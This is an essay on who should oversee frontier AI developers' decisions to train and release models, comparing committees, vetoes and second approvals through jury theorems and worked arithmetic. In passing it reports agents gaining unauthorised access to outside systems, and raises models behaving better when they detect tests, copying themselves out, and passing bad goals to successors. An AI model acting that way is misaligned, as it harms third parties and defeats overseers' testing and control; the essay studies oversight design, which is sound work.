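# Who should oversee a frontier AI developer's decisions to train and release models

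## The decisions at stake and the ways to divide power over them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. They regularly have to decide whether to start or continue a large training run, and whether to let people outside the company use the resulting model. These models are very useful, but a bad decision can hurt people who had no part in it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

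People, mostly senior company staff, still make these decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy, and safety and security committees as decision-makers. It also warns that developers may soon hand some approvals to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. How to oversee the decisions is an open question. One body can vote and have the final say, or several bodies can each hold part of the power and check one another.

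### From planning to withdrawal

A training decision is any decision to start, scale up, pause or resume a large training run. The developer first plans how much computing power, money and data to spend on a model. Someone then has to approve the pre-training run, the long and costly phase in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Further approvals follow as the company scales up the run and moves on to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and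 concedes that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The next decision is whether the company's own staff and agents may use the model. This internal deployment typically lasts weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's own figures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Whoever approves internal deployment is therefore approving a great deal of activity that no person will review.

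Testing can take place at several points in the sequence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists tests during training, before deployment and after it. The decision at this step is whether the results are good enough to go on, and a company can determine much of the answer in advance by choosing which tests to run. The release decision is whether to let outsiders use the model, fully or in restricted form. A developer may release gradually, admit only approved users, or keep the model on its own computers and sell access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists adding safeguards, halting deployment or recalling the model as the remaining options if the risk later proves unacceptable.

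Public argument tends to focus too narrowly on the release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of them small ones that make it inevitable, such as classing an incident as minor. Models can also cause harm before they are released. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations.

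Developers partly recognise this in their own safety frameworks, which are published policies linking capability thresholds to required safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the highest threshold, "Critical", needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI has been rewriting that document since August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By November the company was describing three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model may advance from one to the next (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

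Law has been slower to cover the early stages. A drug company must show the American regulator its trial protocols before testing begins, whereas AI rules mostly apply to external release, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026). That account is already slightly out of date. By April, *Risk Reporting* could cite three regulatory frameworks that require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, though a duty to report still leaves the decision with the developer.

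### False approvals and false refusals

An overseer can err by approving a training run or release that should have been refused (a false approval), or by blocking or delaying one that was safe enough (a false refusal). Both terms describe the decision rather than its outcome, since a reckless approval may turn out harmless by luck.

Releasing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one harm different people. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first, and the developer suffers later through lawsuits, lost trust or new regulation. If the overseer refuses a safe model, the developer loses revenue and perhaps falls behind its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues fairly state the developers' complaint that a company pausing while others carry on could lose years of work and leave the world no safer. Users lose as well. While preparing its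 Astra model for release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems against attack.

It matters who decides because a developer may bear all the loss from refusing a safe model but only part of the harm from approving an unsafe one. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe, *A* the harm from a false approval and *R* the loss from a false refusal. The expected loss is *pA* from approving and (1 − *p*)*R* from refusing, so approval is the better choice only when *p* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false approval is 100 times as bad for society as a false refusal. Society should then accept a risk of at most 1/101, or about 1%. If the developer bears all of *R* but only a tenth of *A*, its ratio is 10 to 1, and it will accept a risk of up to 1/11, or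 about 9%. If everyone agrees that the risk is 5%, the developer will approve the model, while the public would refuse it.

By the same reasoning, an overseer who is held responsible for disasters but gains nothing from a good model will refuse too often. Few people will notice, because a mistaken refusal causes no accident to investigate. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away sick patients.

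In practice, nobody can measure *p* directly. OpenAI says that it judges holistically whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it has treated models as having crossed when it could not rule this out. Such a rule reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, and only better evidence reduces both.

### What a company can take back

The arithmetic leaves out time. A company can correct some errors once it discovers them, and a correctable error is much cheaper.

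| Decision | What the company can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start or scale up a run | It can halt the run and resume later from a saved copy | The money spent, and anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Deploy internally | It can cut off staff and agents | Theft of the model, and the model's influence on its successors |
| Release on its own computers | It can restrict or end access | Harm that users have already done |
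| Publish the weights | It can withhold the next version | Every copy that others have downloaded |
| Refuse or delay | It can approve later | The lost time |

Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Publishing the weights is the clearest case of an irreversible decision, because the developer cannot recall them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also remark that once the weights are public, there is no longer a company in which to place a supervisor.

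Internal deployment may be harder to reverse than it looks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a thief could steal the weights of a model that only employees use, and that a powerful enough model might copy itself out of the company's computers before training had finished. Pistillo and colleagues describe a slower route, in which a model with bad goals helps to build its successor and passes those goals on. Switching off the older model later would not remove them. This last possibility is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown it happening at a developer. If it is right, any refusal would have to come well before release.

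A refusal is easier to reverse than the publication of a model's weights, because the overseer can approve the same request a month later. That month's delay could have permanent effects if a small lead grows until rivals cannot catch up, which some developers expect once models help to build their successors. But this is a rather special assumption, and publishing weights is irreversible whether or not it holds. There is therefore a good argument for requiring more agreement before an irreversible step than before one the company can reverse.

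### Boards, committees and shareholders

Most proposals for oversight build on ordinary corporate governance, which for American developers usually means Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* chapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The board may delegate nearly all its authority to a committee of as few as one director, but a committee cannot change the company's bylaws or approve, on the board's behalf, matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Shareholders elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote. The company's charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and Anthropic has used this kind of provision to give a trust a say over its board.

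Anthropic, like OpenAI's operating company, is a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter defines this as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This legal form permits a board to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make it do so. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that it could not judge the sale of such a company by the usual test of whether the directors sought the highest price, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests properly, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth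 if that is less). A member of the public harmed by a release cannot sue on those grounds.

### One deciding body or several

Under single-chamber oversight, one body makes the final decision by majority vote. An ordinary board is the simplest example. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors must attend and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five can meet and three can bind the company. The bylaws may require a supermajority, which is a set share of votes larger than half. This makes approval harder, but one body still decides.

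Under separated powers, each body has a different role, such as proposing, assessing, approving, auditing or appointing, and none can complete the decision alone. For example, when a Delaware company wants to sell substantially all its assets, the board must propose the sale and the shareholders must approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse has sketched a similar division for a hypothetical AI project run by the American government. A board of technical experts would approve or reject the training of new models, a separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint, and internal auditors would examine how well the project managed that risk.

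A countervailing check is one body's power to limit another, such as a veto, an audit or a right of removal. Shareholders who can dismiss the directors hold such a check. They do not decide whether to release a model, but the directors who do must consider how shareholders will react. Separated powers always include such checks, and a single deciding body may face some too, so the structures differ by degree.

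The important difference between ways of dividing power over these decisions is who has stop authority, the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model, as distinct from the power to advise or publish. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The advisory group cannot block anything, so counting committees is a poor way to compare arrangements. Outsiders often cannot find out who has stop authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on disclosure of its governance structure because its framework described how it plans, evaluates and decides without enough detail on which bodies take part.

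The main arguments for a single oversight body are speed and accountability. One committee can meet at short notice, and if it makes a mistake, everyone knows who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision because responsibility is so easily lost in committees. If a second body must also approve decisions, each may be less careful because it trusts the other to catch problems.

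The case against a single oversight body is that its members usually rely on the same test results and briefings, many of which come from people who want the project to go ahead. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them, which is reasonable for most business decisions but gives directors little incentive to investigate independently. Condorcet's jury theorem supports trusting large majorities, but only if their members do not all make the same mistake. A second body with its own evidence might catch an error that the whole first body shares, but it will also cause delays and sometimes reject a model that was safe enough.

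Deadlock is the hardest of these costs to judge, because its effect depends on what happens by default. If two bodies must agree before a run starts, disagreement prevents it, and the worst result is a false refusal. But if both must agree before anyone can stop a run, disagreement keeps it going. Splitting power therefore makes a developer more or less cautious depending on which decision is split. Rocket launch teams avoid this problem by polling every station and letting a single "no-go" hold the countdown. Similarly, Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. Under an arrangement like this, many people must approve the work but any one of them can stop it, and the rules must still specify who may restart it.

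## How a well-informed majority can be wrong

The usual reason for trusting a committee's majority over any one of its members is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. A release decision fits this reasonably well if the correct answer is to approve a model that is safe enough and refuse one that isn't.

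### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a committee has *n* members, an odd number so that it cannot tie, and each has the same probability *c* of voting correctly. Suppose also that the votes are independent, so that one member's mistake makes a mistake by another no more likely. The probability that the majority is correct is then

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *c*ᵏ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* is the number of correct votes, the sum runs from the smallest majority, (*n* + 1)/2, up to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. The theorem says that if *c* is above one half, *P* rises as the committee grows and approaches certainty. If *c* is below one half, adding members makes the majority worse.

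If seven members are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are 22.7%, 31.8%, 24.7% and 8.2%, so the majority is right 87.4% of the time. These figures, like the later ones for imaginary committees, are illustrations calculated from invented inputs, and nobody has measured them at a developer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that it is hard to defend assuming both that each committee member is more likely to be right than wrong and that members' votes are independent. Across all the cases a committee might face, its members are probably right more often than not, but their votes are not independent because the same evidence sways all of them. Independence becomes plausible again if we consider one case at a time, with its evidence fixed. But in some cases the evidence is misleading, and each member is then more likely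 to be wrong than right.

### When every member reads the same file

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) examine how Condorcet's jury theorem changes when members share their evidence, as a safety committee does if it relies on one file of test results. In their model the truth affects votes only through the shared evidence, whereas in Condorcet's it affects each vote separately. They call the evidence misleading when even an ideal observer, who interprets it as well as anyone could, would reach the wrong answer. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the scene of a crime. They assume that each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal observer, and that jurors misread the evidence independently of one another.

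Suppose seven members read the same file and decide by majority vote. The file is misleading one time in ten, and each member reads it properly 70% of the time. When the file is sound, each member is right 70% of the time and the majority is right 87.4% of the time. When the file is misleading, a proper reading gives the wrong answer, so each member is right only 30% of the time and the majority is right 12.6% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 79.9% of the time (0.9 × 87.4% + 0.1 × 12.6%). This example uses Dietrich and List's formula, but the inputs and results are not from their work.

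| Members | Independent votes, each right 70% of the time | One shared file, misleading one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 87.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | just under 90% |

Misleading files would cause part of the fall from 87.4% to 79.9% even if members didn't share them. They reduce each member's own accuracy to 66%, and seven independent members with that accuracy would reach 81.6%. Sharing the file therefore lowers a small committee's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Its more important effect is to limit how accurate a committee of any size can be. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, here 90%, and can never exceed it. Neither better readers nor discussion, which can be treated in the model as part of the evidence, would raise that limit.

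A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence than it seems when all the voters rely on the same file. If a model was as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone read the file, seven independent approvals would make the odds about 376 to 1 that it is safe. Seven approvals based on one shared file would make them about 9 to 1, which leaves a risk of just over 10%. Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, if society should accept a risk of only about 1%, as in the earlier example, no vote on this file could justify the release unless there were already good grounds for thinking the model safe.

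Nobody knows how often a developer's safety file misleads, and one in ten is only a guess used for the arithmetic. Managers who want a release can choose tests that make the file reassuring without writing anything false. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Every committee member would then see the same good behaviour, so adding members would make the committee more confident without correcting its mistake.

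### Votes that move together

Shared evidence is only one reason members make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that any common cause of votes can have this effect, even a courtroom so hot that all the jurors think less clearly. The members of a safety committee may have trained in the same field, worked at the same few companies and learned to worry about the same dangers. If none of them knows much about biology, they could all miss the same biological risk.

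How much correlation between votes matters depends on its form. Ladha's 1992 article on correlated votes considered how free speech helps keep correlations low. As Dietrich and List explain, in models in this tradition, moderate correlation usually only slows a growing jury's approach to certainty. In one of the two theorems in Kaniovski's *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), positive correlation makes a jury less accurate, and adding members can reduce its accuracy further until it reaches a certain size. Kaniovski also finds a family of cases in which correlation has no effect, so the correlation between votes is not enough to tell how good a committee is.

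Deference to a respected colleague can leave a committee barely more accurate than that colleague alone. Suppose one of the seven members is the company's chief scientist, and each of the other six copies the chief scientist's vote half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is now right only 73.1% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a very large committee's accuracy approaches certainty only if members copy the leader less than 1 − 1/(2*c*) of the time, where *c* is each member's chance of being right. That limit is about 29% here.

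### Voting against one's own judgement

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that even when all members want the right answer, it may not be rational for all of them to vote honestly, because one vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of one of eleven jurors, whose private information suggests guilt. Her vote matters only if the other ten are divided five to five. Taken with her own information, that makes six signs of guilt against five of innocence, which is too little to convict, so she should vote to acquit. If every juror reasons this way, they will acquit a defendant whom each had private reason to think guilty.

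On a committee that must be unanimous to approve a release, the same reasoning favours approval. A member with doubts can change the result only if all six of her colleagues vote yes. If she assumes that each of them has seen reassuring evidence, the odds that the model is safe are about 69 to 1 despite her doubts, and she may well vote yes too. Her colleagues may have had the same doubts and reasoned the same way. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a unanimity rule can therefore lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise with the size of the jury. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, though the groups'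 decisions did not always match the theory.

Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that people often vote like this, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result that even a slight wish to vote honestly will usually prevail. This argument is good for elections but weaker for committees. If a committee has seven independent members who are each right 70% of the time, any one member's vote decides the result nearly one time in five, because the other six split evenly that often.

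Strategic voting is probably one of the smaller problems for a safety committee, whose members can talk before they vote. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that where honest voting would produce a good group decision, there is also a way for fully strategic voters to produce one. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) found general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote dishonestly if they can talk before voting or if their disagreement can end in a mistrial. Under those conditions, unanimity produced fewer errors than any other rule.

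### What members know but never mention

Talking helps only if members say what the others don't already know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether they do. They asked university students to choose a student president from three invented candidates, each with a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A had eight favourable facts, while B and C had four each. All three had four unfavourable facts. The students first read about the candidates on their own, then decided in groups of four.

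In one condition, 72 students read all the facts. In a second, 84 students each read only two of A's eight favourable facts but all four unfavourable ones, and all of B's favourable facts but only one unfavourable one. B looked better to each of them, although each group of four had all the facts between them. In a third, another 72 students read selections that also hid A's strengths but left the group divided between B and C.

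Groups whose members had all read the full profiles chose A 83% of the time. Groups whose members each had only part of the information could have pieced together the full profiles, but they tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. Memory tests suggested that the discussion had reinforced members' one-sided views of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance, since a fact that everyone knows has more opportunities to come up. If each member of a committee of seven has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all will come up 92% of the time and a fact known to one only 30% of the time. People also more easily remember facts that support their existing preference, and they feel they ought to argue for it.

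Later experiments mostly produced similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies from 25 years of research. *Quality of group decisions by board members* reports their finding that groups often fail to share what individual members know and tend to stay with the option most members preferred at the start. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

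A safety committee faces the same difficulty as the students choosing an imaginary president, even though it has more at stake and can send for more documents. One member may know that engineers cut a test short, and another that an outsider nearly got into the computers that hold the model's weights. Neither fact might seem alarming alone, and if nobody puts the two together, seven well-informed people can approve a model they would have refused if they had all known both facts.

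### Voting on the conditions or on the release

Even if the members are candid and well informed, the result can depend on which question they vote on. Suppose a company may release a model only if the model cannot seriously help an attacker, its safeguards work, and its weights are secure against theft. Seven members judge each condition as follows.

| Members | Too weak to help an attacker | Safeguards work | Weights are secure | All three met |
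|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Two | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | 5–2 yes | 5–2 yes | 5–2 yes | 6–1 no |

Each condition passes comfortably, so a committee that votes on them separately will approve the release. But six of the seven members think at least one condition is not met, so the committee would refuse the release if it held a single vote on it. Scholars call this the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. The two methods give different results even though nobody has reasoned badly and the members agree that all three conditions are necessary.

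Neither procedure is always better. Suppose that each member judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently, and supports release only if all three seem to be met. If the committee votes on each condition separately, it would approve 66.8% of the models that meet all three conditions and 9.6% of those that fail exactly one. If it votes once on the release as a whole, it would approve 18.8% of the first group and 1.1% of the second. The single vote may be the better choice where a false approval would be catastrophic, but it refuses so many safe models that a developer would quickly find it intolerable if the committee's members were really this unreliable.

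The person who sets the agenda may decide the outcome without anyone noticing. Safety frameworks already divide risk into separate thresholds and safeguards, so a committee would naturally vote on each one. A manager who wanted the release would have good reason to prefer separate votes. The committee's rules should therefore specify what it will vote on before members see any results.

### Majorities against single experts

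These weaknesses are poor reasons for giving the decision to one person, who can also read a misleading file or overlook a biological risk. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) offer a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Members can be incompetent in some cases, provided that any given degree of competence is at least as common as the same degree of incompetence. For example, they must be right 70% of the time in at least as many cases as they are right 30% of the time. In the case of the misleading file, which easily meets this condition, a committee of seven was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 66% for one member.

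But this compares the committee with a typical member, and the theorem assumes that all members are equally good. An expert who is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than a majority vote of seven independent members who are each right 70% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that when votes are independent, the most accurate rule generally gives more weight to better judges. In this example, the expert's vote should count about 2.6 times as much as an ordinary member's. But developers have made few release decisions whose correctness anyone can check, so it would be hard to know who deserves the extra weight.

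A more serious problem for safety is that a committee can improve its overall accuracy while getting worse at catching dangerous models, because overall accuracy treats a false approval and a false refusal as equally bad. Suppose that danger is harder to recognise than safety, so that each member is right about 90% of safe models but only 40% of unsafe ones, and that one model in ten is unsafe. One member is then right 85% of the time and a majority of seven 92.7%, but the majority would catch only 29% of the unsafe models, against 40% for the single member. Before trusting a majority, then, one would want to know how well its members recognise dangerous models in particular.

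### What can help inside one committee

Some remedies leave the decision to the committee alone. A secret first vote, taken before anyone has spoken, prevents members from copying the chief scientist. In the example above, it would restore the majority's accuracy from 73.1% to 87.4%, provided the first votes were final or members kept to them. It would not correct a misleading file, and it might encourage members to defend their first opinions, which contributed to the problem in the experiments on hidden information. The committee could reduce that risk by asking each member to write down the relevant facts as well as a vote. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* notes that people who try, before a meeting, to recall what they know are more likely to mention facts that only they have.

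Diverse members help most when they bring different information. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, from the Computational Model Library, finds in a computer simulation that including groups with access to different evidence can improve verdicts, and that diversity can make the information a jury discusses less repetitive. Seven machine-learning researchers from different countries might overlook the same things if they all read the same papers, whereas a biologist, a security engineer and someone who has investigated accidents would probably overlook different things.

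A committee can also appoint someone to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the important facts are harder to bring out.

Of these measures, only separate briefings directly target the limit that a shared file puts on the majority's accuracy. Suppose any file misleads one time in ten. If seven members all read the same file perfectly, they will be right 90% of the time. If each perfectly reads a different file, and the files fail independently, the majority will be right 99.7% of the time. That is the most favourable case. If members read properly only 70% of the time, separate files raise accuracy only from 79.9% to 81.6%, so careful reading matters too. Separate briefings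 also scatter information, as happened in the student groups that failed, so each member should report in writing what their briefing contained before the discussion starts.

The files must also differ in substance. If the same managers commission all seven, they can leave the same awkward result out of each, which is one reason to consider a second body with its own evidence. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every file based on tests will mislead in the same way, so at least one should draw on something else, such as records of the model's ordinary work inside the company.

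## What a second approval or a veto changes

A company that gives a second body power over a release can require both bodies to approve or let either approve alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared these rules for people choosing between good and bad investment projects. The evaluators in their model all want the same outcome but sometimes misjudge a project, and they tell one another only whether they approve.

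### Both must approve, or either may

Let *a* be the probability that one body approves an unsafe model, and *r* the probability that it refuses a safe one. Suppose a second body has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

If both bodies must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when both wrongly approve it, which has probability *a*². A safe model is refused when at least one body wrongly refuses it, which has probability 1 − (1 − *r*)². Requiring two approvals always lowers the probability of a false approval and raises the probability of a false refusal. If either body may approve alone, the probability of a false refusal falls to *r*², because both bodies must wrongly refuse, and the probability of a false approval rises to 1 − (1 − *a*)². Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy.

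If two bodies each approve unsafe models and refuse safe ones at the same rate *e*, requiring both to approve gives a false approval rate of *e*² and a false refusal rate of 1 − (1 − *e*)². The earlier committee of seven independent members, each right 70% of the time, errs 12.6% of the time. Two such committees that must both approve would approve 1.6% of unsafe models and refuse 23.6% of safe ones. If either could approve alone, they would approve 23.6% of unsafe models and refuse 1.6% of safe ones. These percentages, like those below for other imaginary bodies, are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from Sah and Stiglitz.

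A veto has the same effect as a second approval if its holder examines every case. They differ when the holder does nothing, because the release then goes ahead under a veto but not under a second approval. If the second committee examines only half of what the first approves and lets the rest through, false approvals rise from 1.6% to 7.1%, while false refusals fall from 23.6% to 18.1%.

### One larger body

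Comparing one committee of seven with two overstates the benefit of the second committee, because two committees have twice as many judges. A fairer comparison is between two committees of seven and one committee of 14. If the larger committee needs nine votes to approve a release, it will approve 0.8% of unsafe models and refuse 21.9% of safe ones. Both error rates are lower than those of the two committees.

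The larger body does better because requiring two separate majorities disregards the size of each one. A model that gets ten votes, split 7–0 in one committee and 3–4 in the other, fails, while a model that gets only eight, split 4–3 in both, passes. If all 14 members are equally reliable and judge independently, only the total number of votes matters, and ten approvals are better evidence of safety than eight. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient ways to organise decisions. So when the members of both chambers are equally well informed, a single larger body with a suitable threshold can decide at least as well as two chambers.

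If the original committee of seven required five votes instead of four, it would approve 2.9% of unsafe models and refuse 35.3% of safe ones, both higher rates than with two committees. Much of the second committee's apparent advantage therefore comes from having seven more people look at the model.

### What a second file contributes

The comparison changes when the evidence itself can be misleading. Suppose, as in the earlier example of shared evidence, that one in ten files of test results is misleading and that each member reads a file correctly 70% of the time.

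| Arrangement | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One body of seven | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Two bodies of seven, same file, both must approve | 9.1% | 31.1% |
| Two bodies of seven, separate files, both must approve | 4.0% | 36.1% |
| One body of 14, one file, nine votes needed | 8.6% | 29.7% |
| One body of 14, one file, 11 votes needed | 3.6% | 68.0% |
| One body of 14, half reading each of two files, nine votes needed | 4.9% | 33.4% |

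If everyone reads the same file, the single body of 14 again makes fewer errors of both kinds than two committees, provided it requires nine votes. But to match two committees that have separate files on false approvals, it would have to get that rate below 4.0%. This would require 11 votes, and the body would then refuse more than two-thirds of safe models.

The gain from adding a second committee comes from the second file it reads. A single body of 14 does about as well as two committees if half its members read one file and half read the other. The case for a separate body therefore depends on whether it protects independent evidence or gives some of the judges different incentives. It may well protect the evidence, because a chair impatient to release a model could cancel a committee's second briefing but would find it harder to cancel the work of another body with its own budget and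 access to the model.

A second body adds little if its members share the first one's blind spots. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, suggests bringing in people from other professions, even if they are less accurate individually. In an extreme example from an article by Ladha, which Vermeule cites, three people who are each right 80% of the time are joined by two who are each right only 30% of the time. The five could reach the correct majority verdict every time if their errors offset one another perfectly, but no developer could count on that.

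Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a technical version of two approvals in *Part III* of a series on controlling AI chips. Two rival groups of countries would each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would be of little use unless the other shared it. Other countries could trust the device if they trusted the two groups not to collude. The separation is still incomplete, because the mechanism that compares the outputs would need protection that both groups trusted.

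### When a second approval pays

Requiring a second approval reduces the probability of approving an unsafe model from *a* to *a*², which is a fall of *a*(1 − *a*). It increases the probability of refusing a safe model from *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)², which is a rise of *r*(1 − *r*). As before, *p* is the probability that the model is unsafe, and *A* and *R* are the losses from a false approval and a false refusal. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, the second approval pays when

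*pA* × *a*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*R* × *r*(1 − *r*)

If the two error rates are equal, they cancel out, leaving *pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*. This means the chance of danger times the loss from a false approval must exceed the chance of safety times the loss from a false refusal. If the chance of danger is 5%, *A* must be more than 19 times *R*.

Sah and Stiglitz use the same inequality, in their own notation, to choose between a hierarchy and a polyarchy, and they explain it by considering split verdicts. A second opinion matters only when the two bodies disagree. If they are equally reliable and err equally in both directions, their opposing verdicts cancel out, leaving the risk as it was before either review. Requiring a second approval is therefore worthwhile if refusal would have been the better choice before any review.

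This helps explain why a developer might resist a second approval even if it agreed with everyone else about the risk. In the earlier example, a false approval was 100 times as bad as a false refusal for society but only ten times as bad for the developer. At a 5% risk, adding a second independent committee of seven would cut society's expected loss by about 60% and raise the developer's by about 27%. An advisory second opinion would not help, because the risk after a split verdict would be 5% again, and this developer would still release the model at any risk up to about 9%.

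A third approval is much harder to defend. It would reduce false approvals only from 1.6% to 0.2% while raising false refusals from 23.6% to 33.2%. At a 5% risk, it is worthwhile only if a false approval is more than about 132 times as bad as a false refusal. At society's ratio of 100, two approvals would therefore be justified but not three.

All these calculations depend on how the bodies err. In the earlier example where danger was harder to recognise than safety, a majority of seven approved 71% of unsafe models and refused only 0.3% of safe ones. Requiring a second independent approval would reduce the share of unsafe models approved to 50% and raise the share of safe models refused only to 0.5%. This would be worthwhile even if a false approval were just over a quarter as bad as a false refusal. But half of the unsafe models would still get through, so better tests would probably help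 more than a third committee.

If both bodies use the same file, the break-even ratio stays at 19 in the symmetric example, but the second approval changes each error rate by only 11 percentage points, compared with 16 when they use separate files.

### Setting a supermajority

The same weighing of losses can determine how many votes a single body should require. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show that an ordinary majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and *pA* equals (1 − *p*)*R*. A higher threshold is best when the first error is more likely than the second and *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*. As a committee grows, its best threshold rises, but by fewer votes than the number of members added.

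If society's ratio is again 100, the risk is 5%, and independent members are each right 70% of the time, a committee of seven should require five votes (71%) and a committee of 21 should require 12 (57%). The larger committee needs a smaller share because a narrow majority of a large independent group is fairly strong evidence. A fixed rule such as two-thirds could therefore be too lax for a small committee and needlessly strict for a large one. If all the members rely on one doubtful file, the argument for relaxing the rule in a larger committee is much weaker.

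A company could also make one body vote twice. Vermeule proposes that the US Supreme Court should have to reach the same conclusion in two separate terms to create a binding precedent. He compares this with requiring six votes out of nine. Both rules make it harder to set a precedent, but the wait between votes also gives critics time to respond and judges time to reconsider. He cites experiments in which people estimated a quantity more accurately when they made two estimates some time apart, although estimates from two different people were better still.

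For an irreversible release, holding two votes a few weeks apart would be a simple precaution against haste. The second vote would do little to correct errors caused by a misleading file unless someone gathered new evidence after the first.

### The long argument over second chambers

*Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020) distinguishes two traditional justifications for a second chamber, that it improves the quality of laws and that it prevents a concentration of power. The arithmetic above tests only the claim about the quality of laws.

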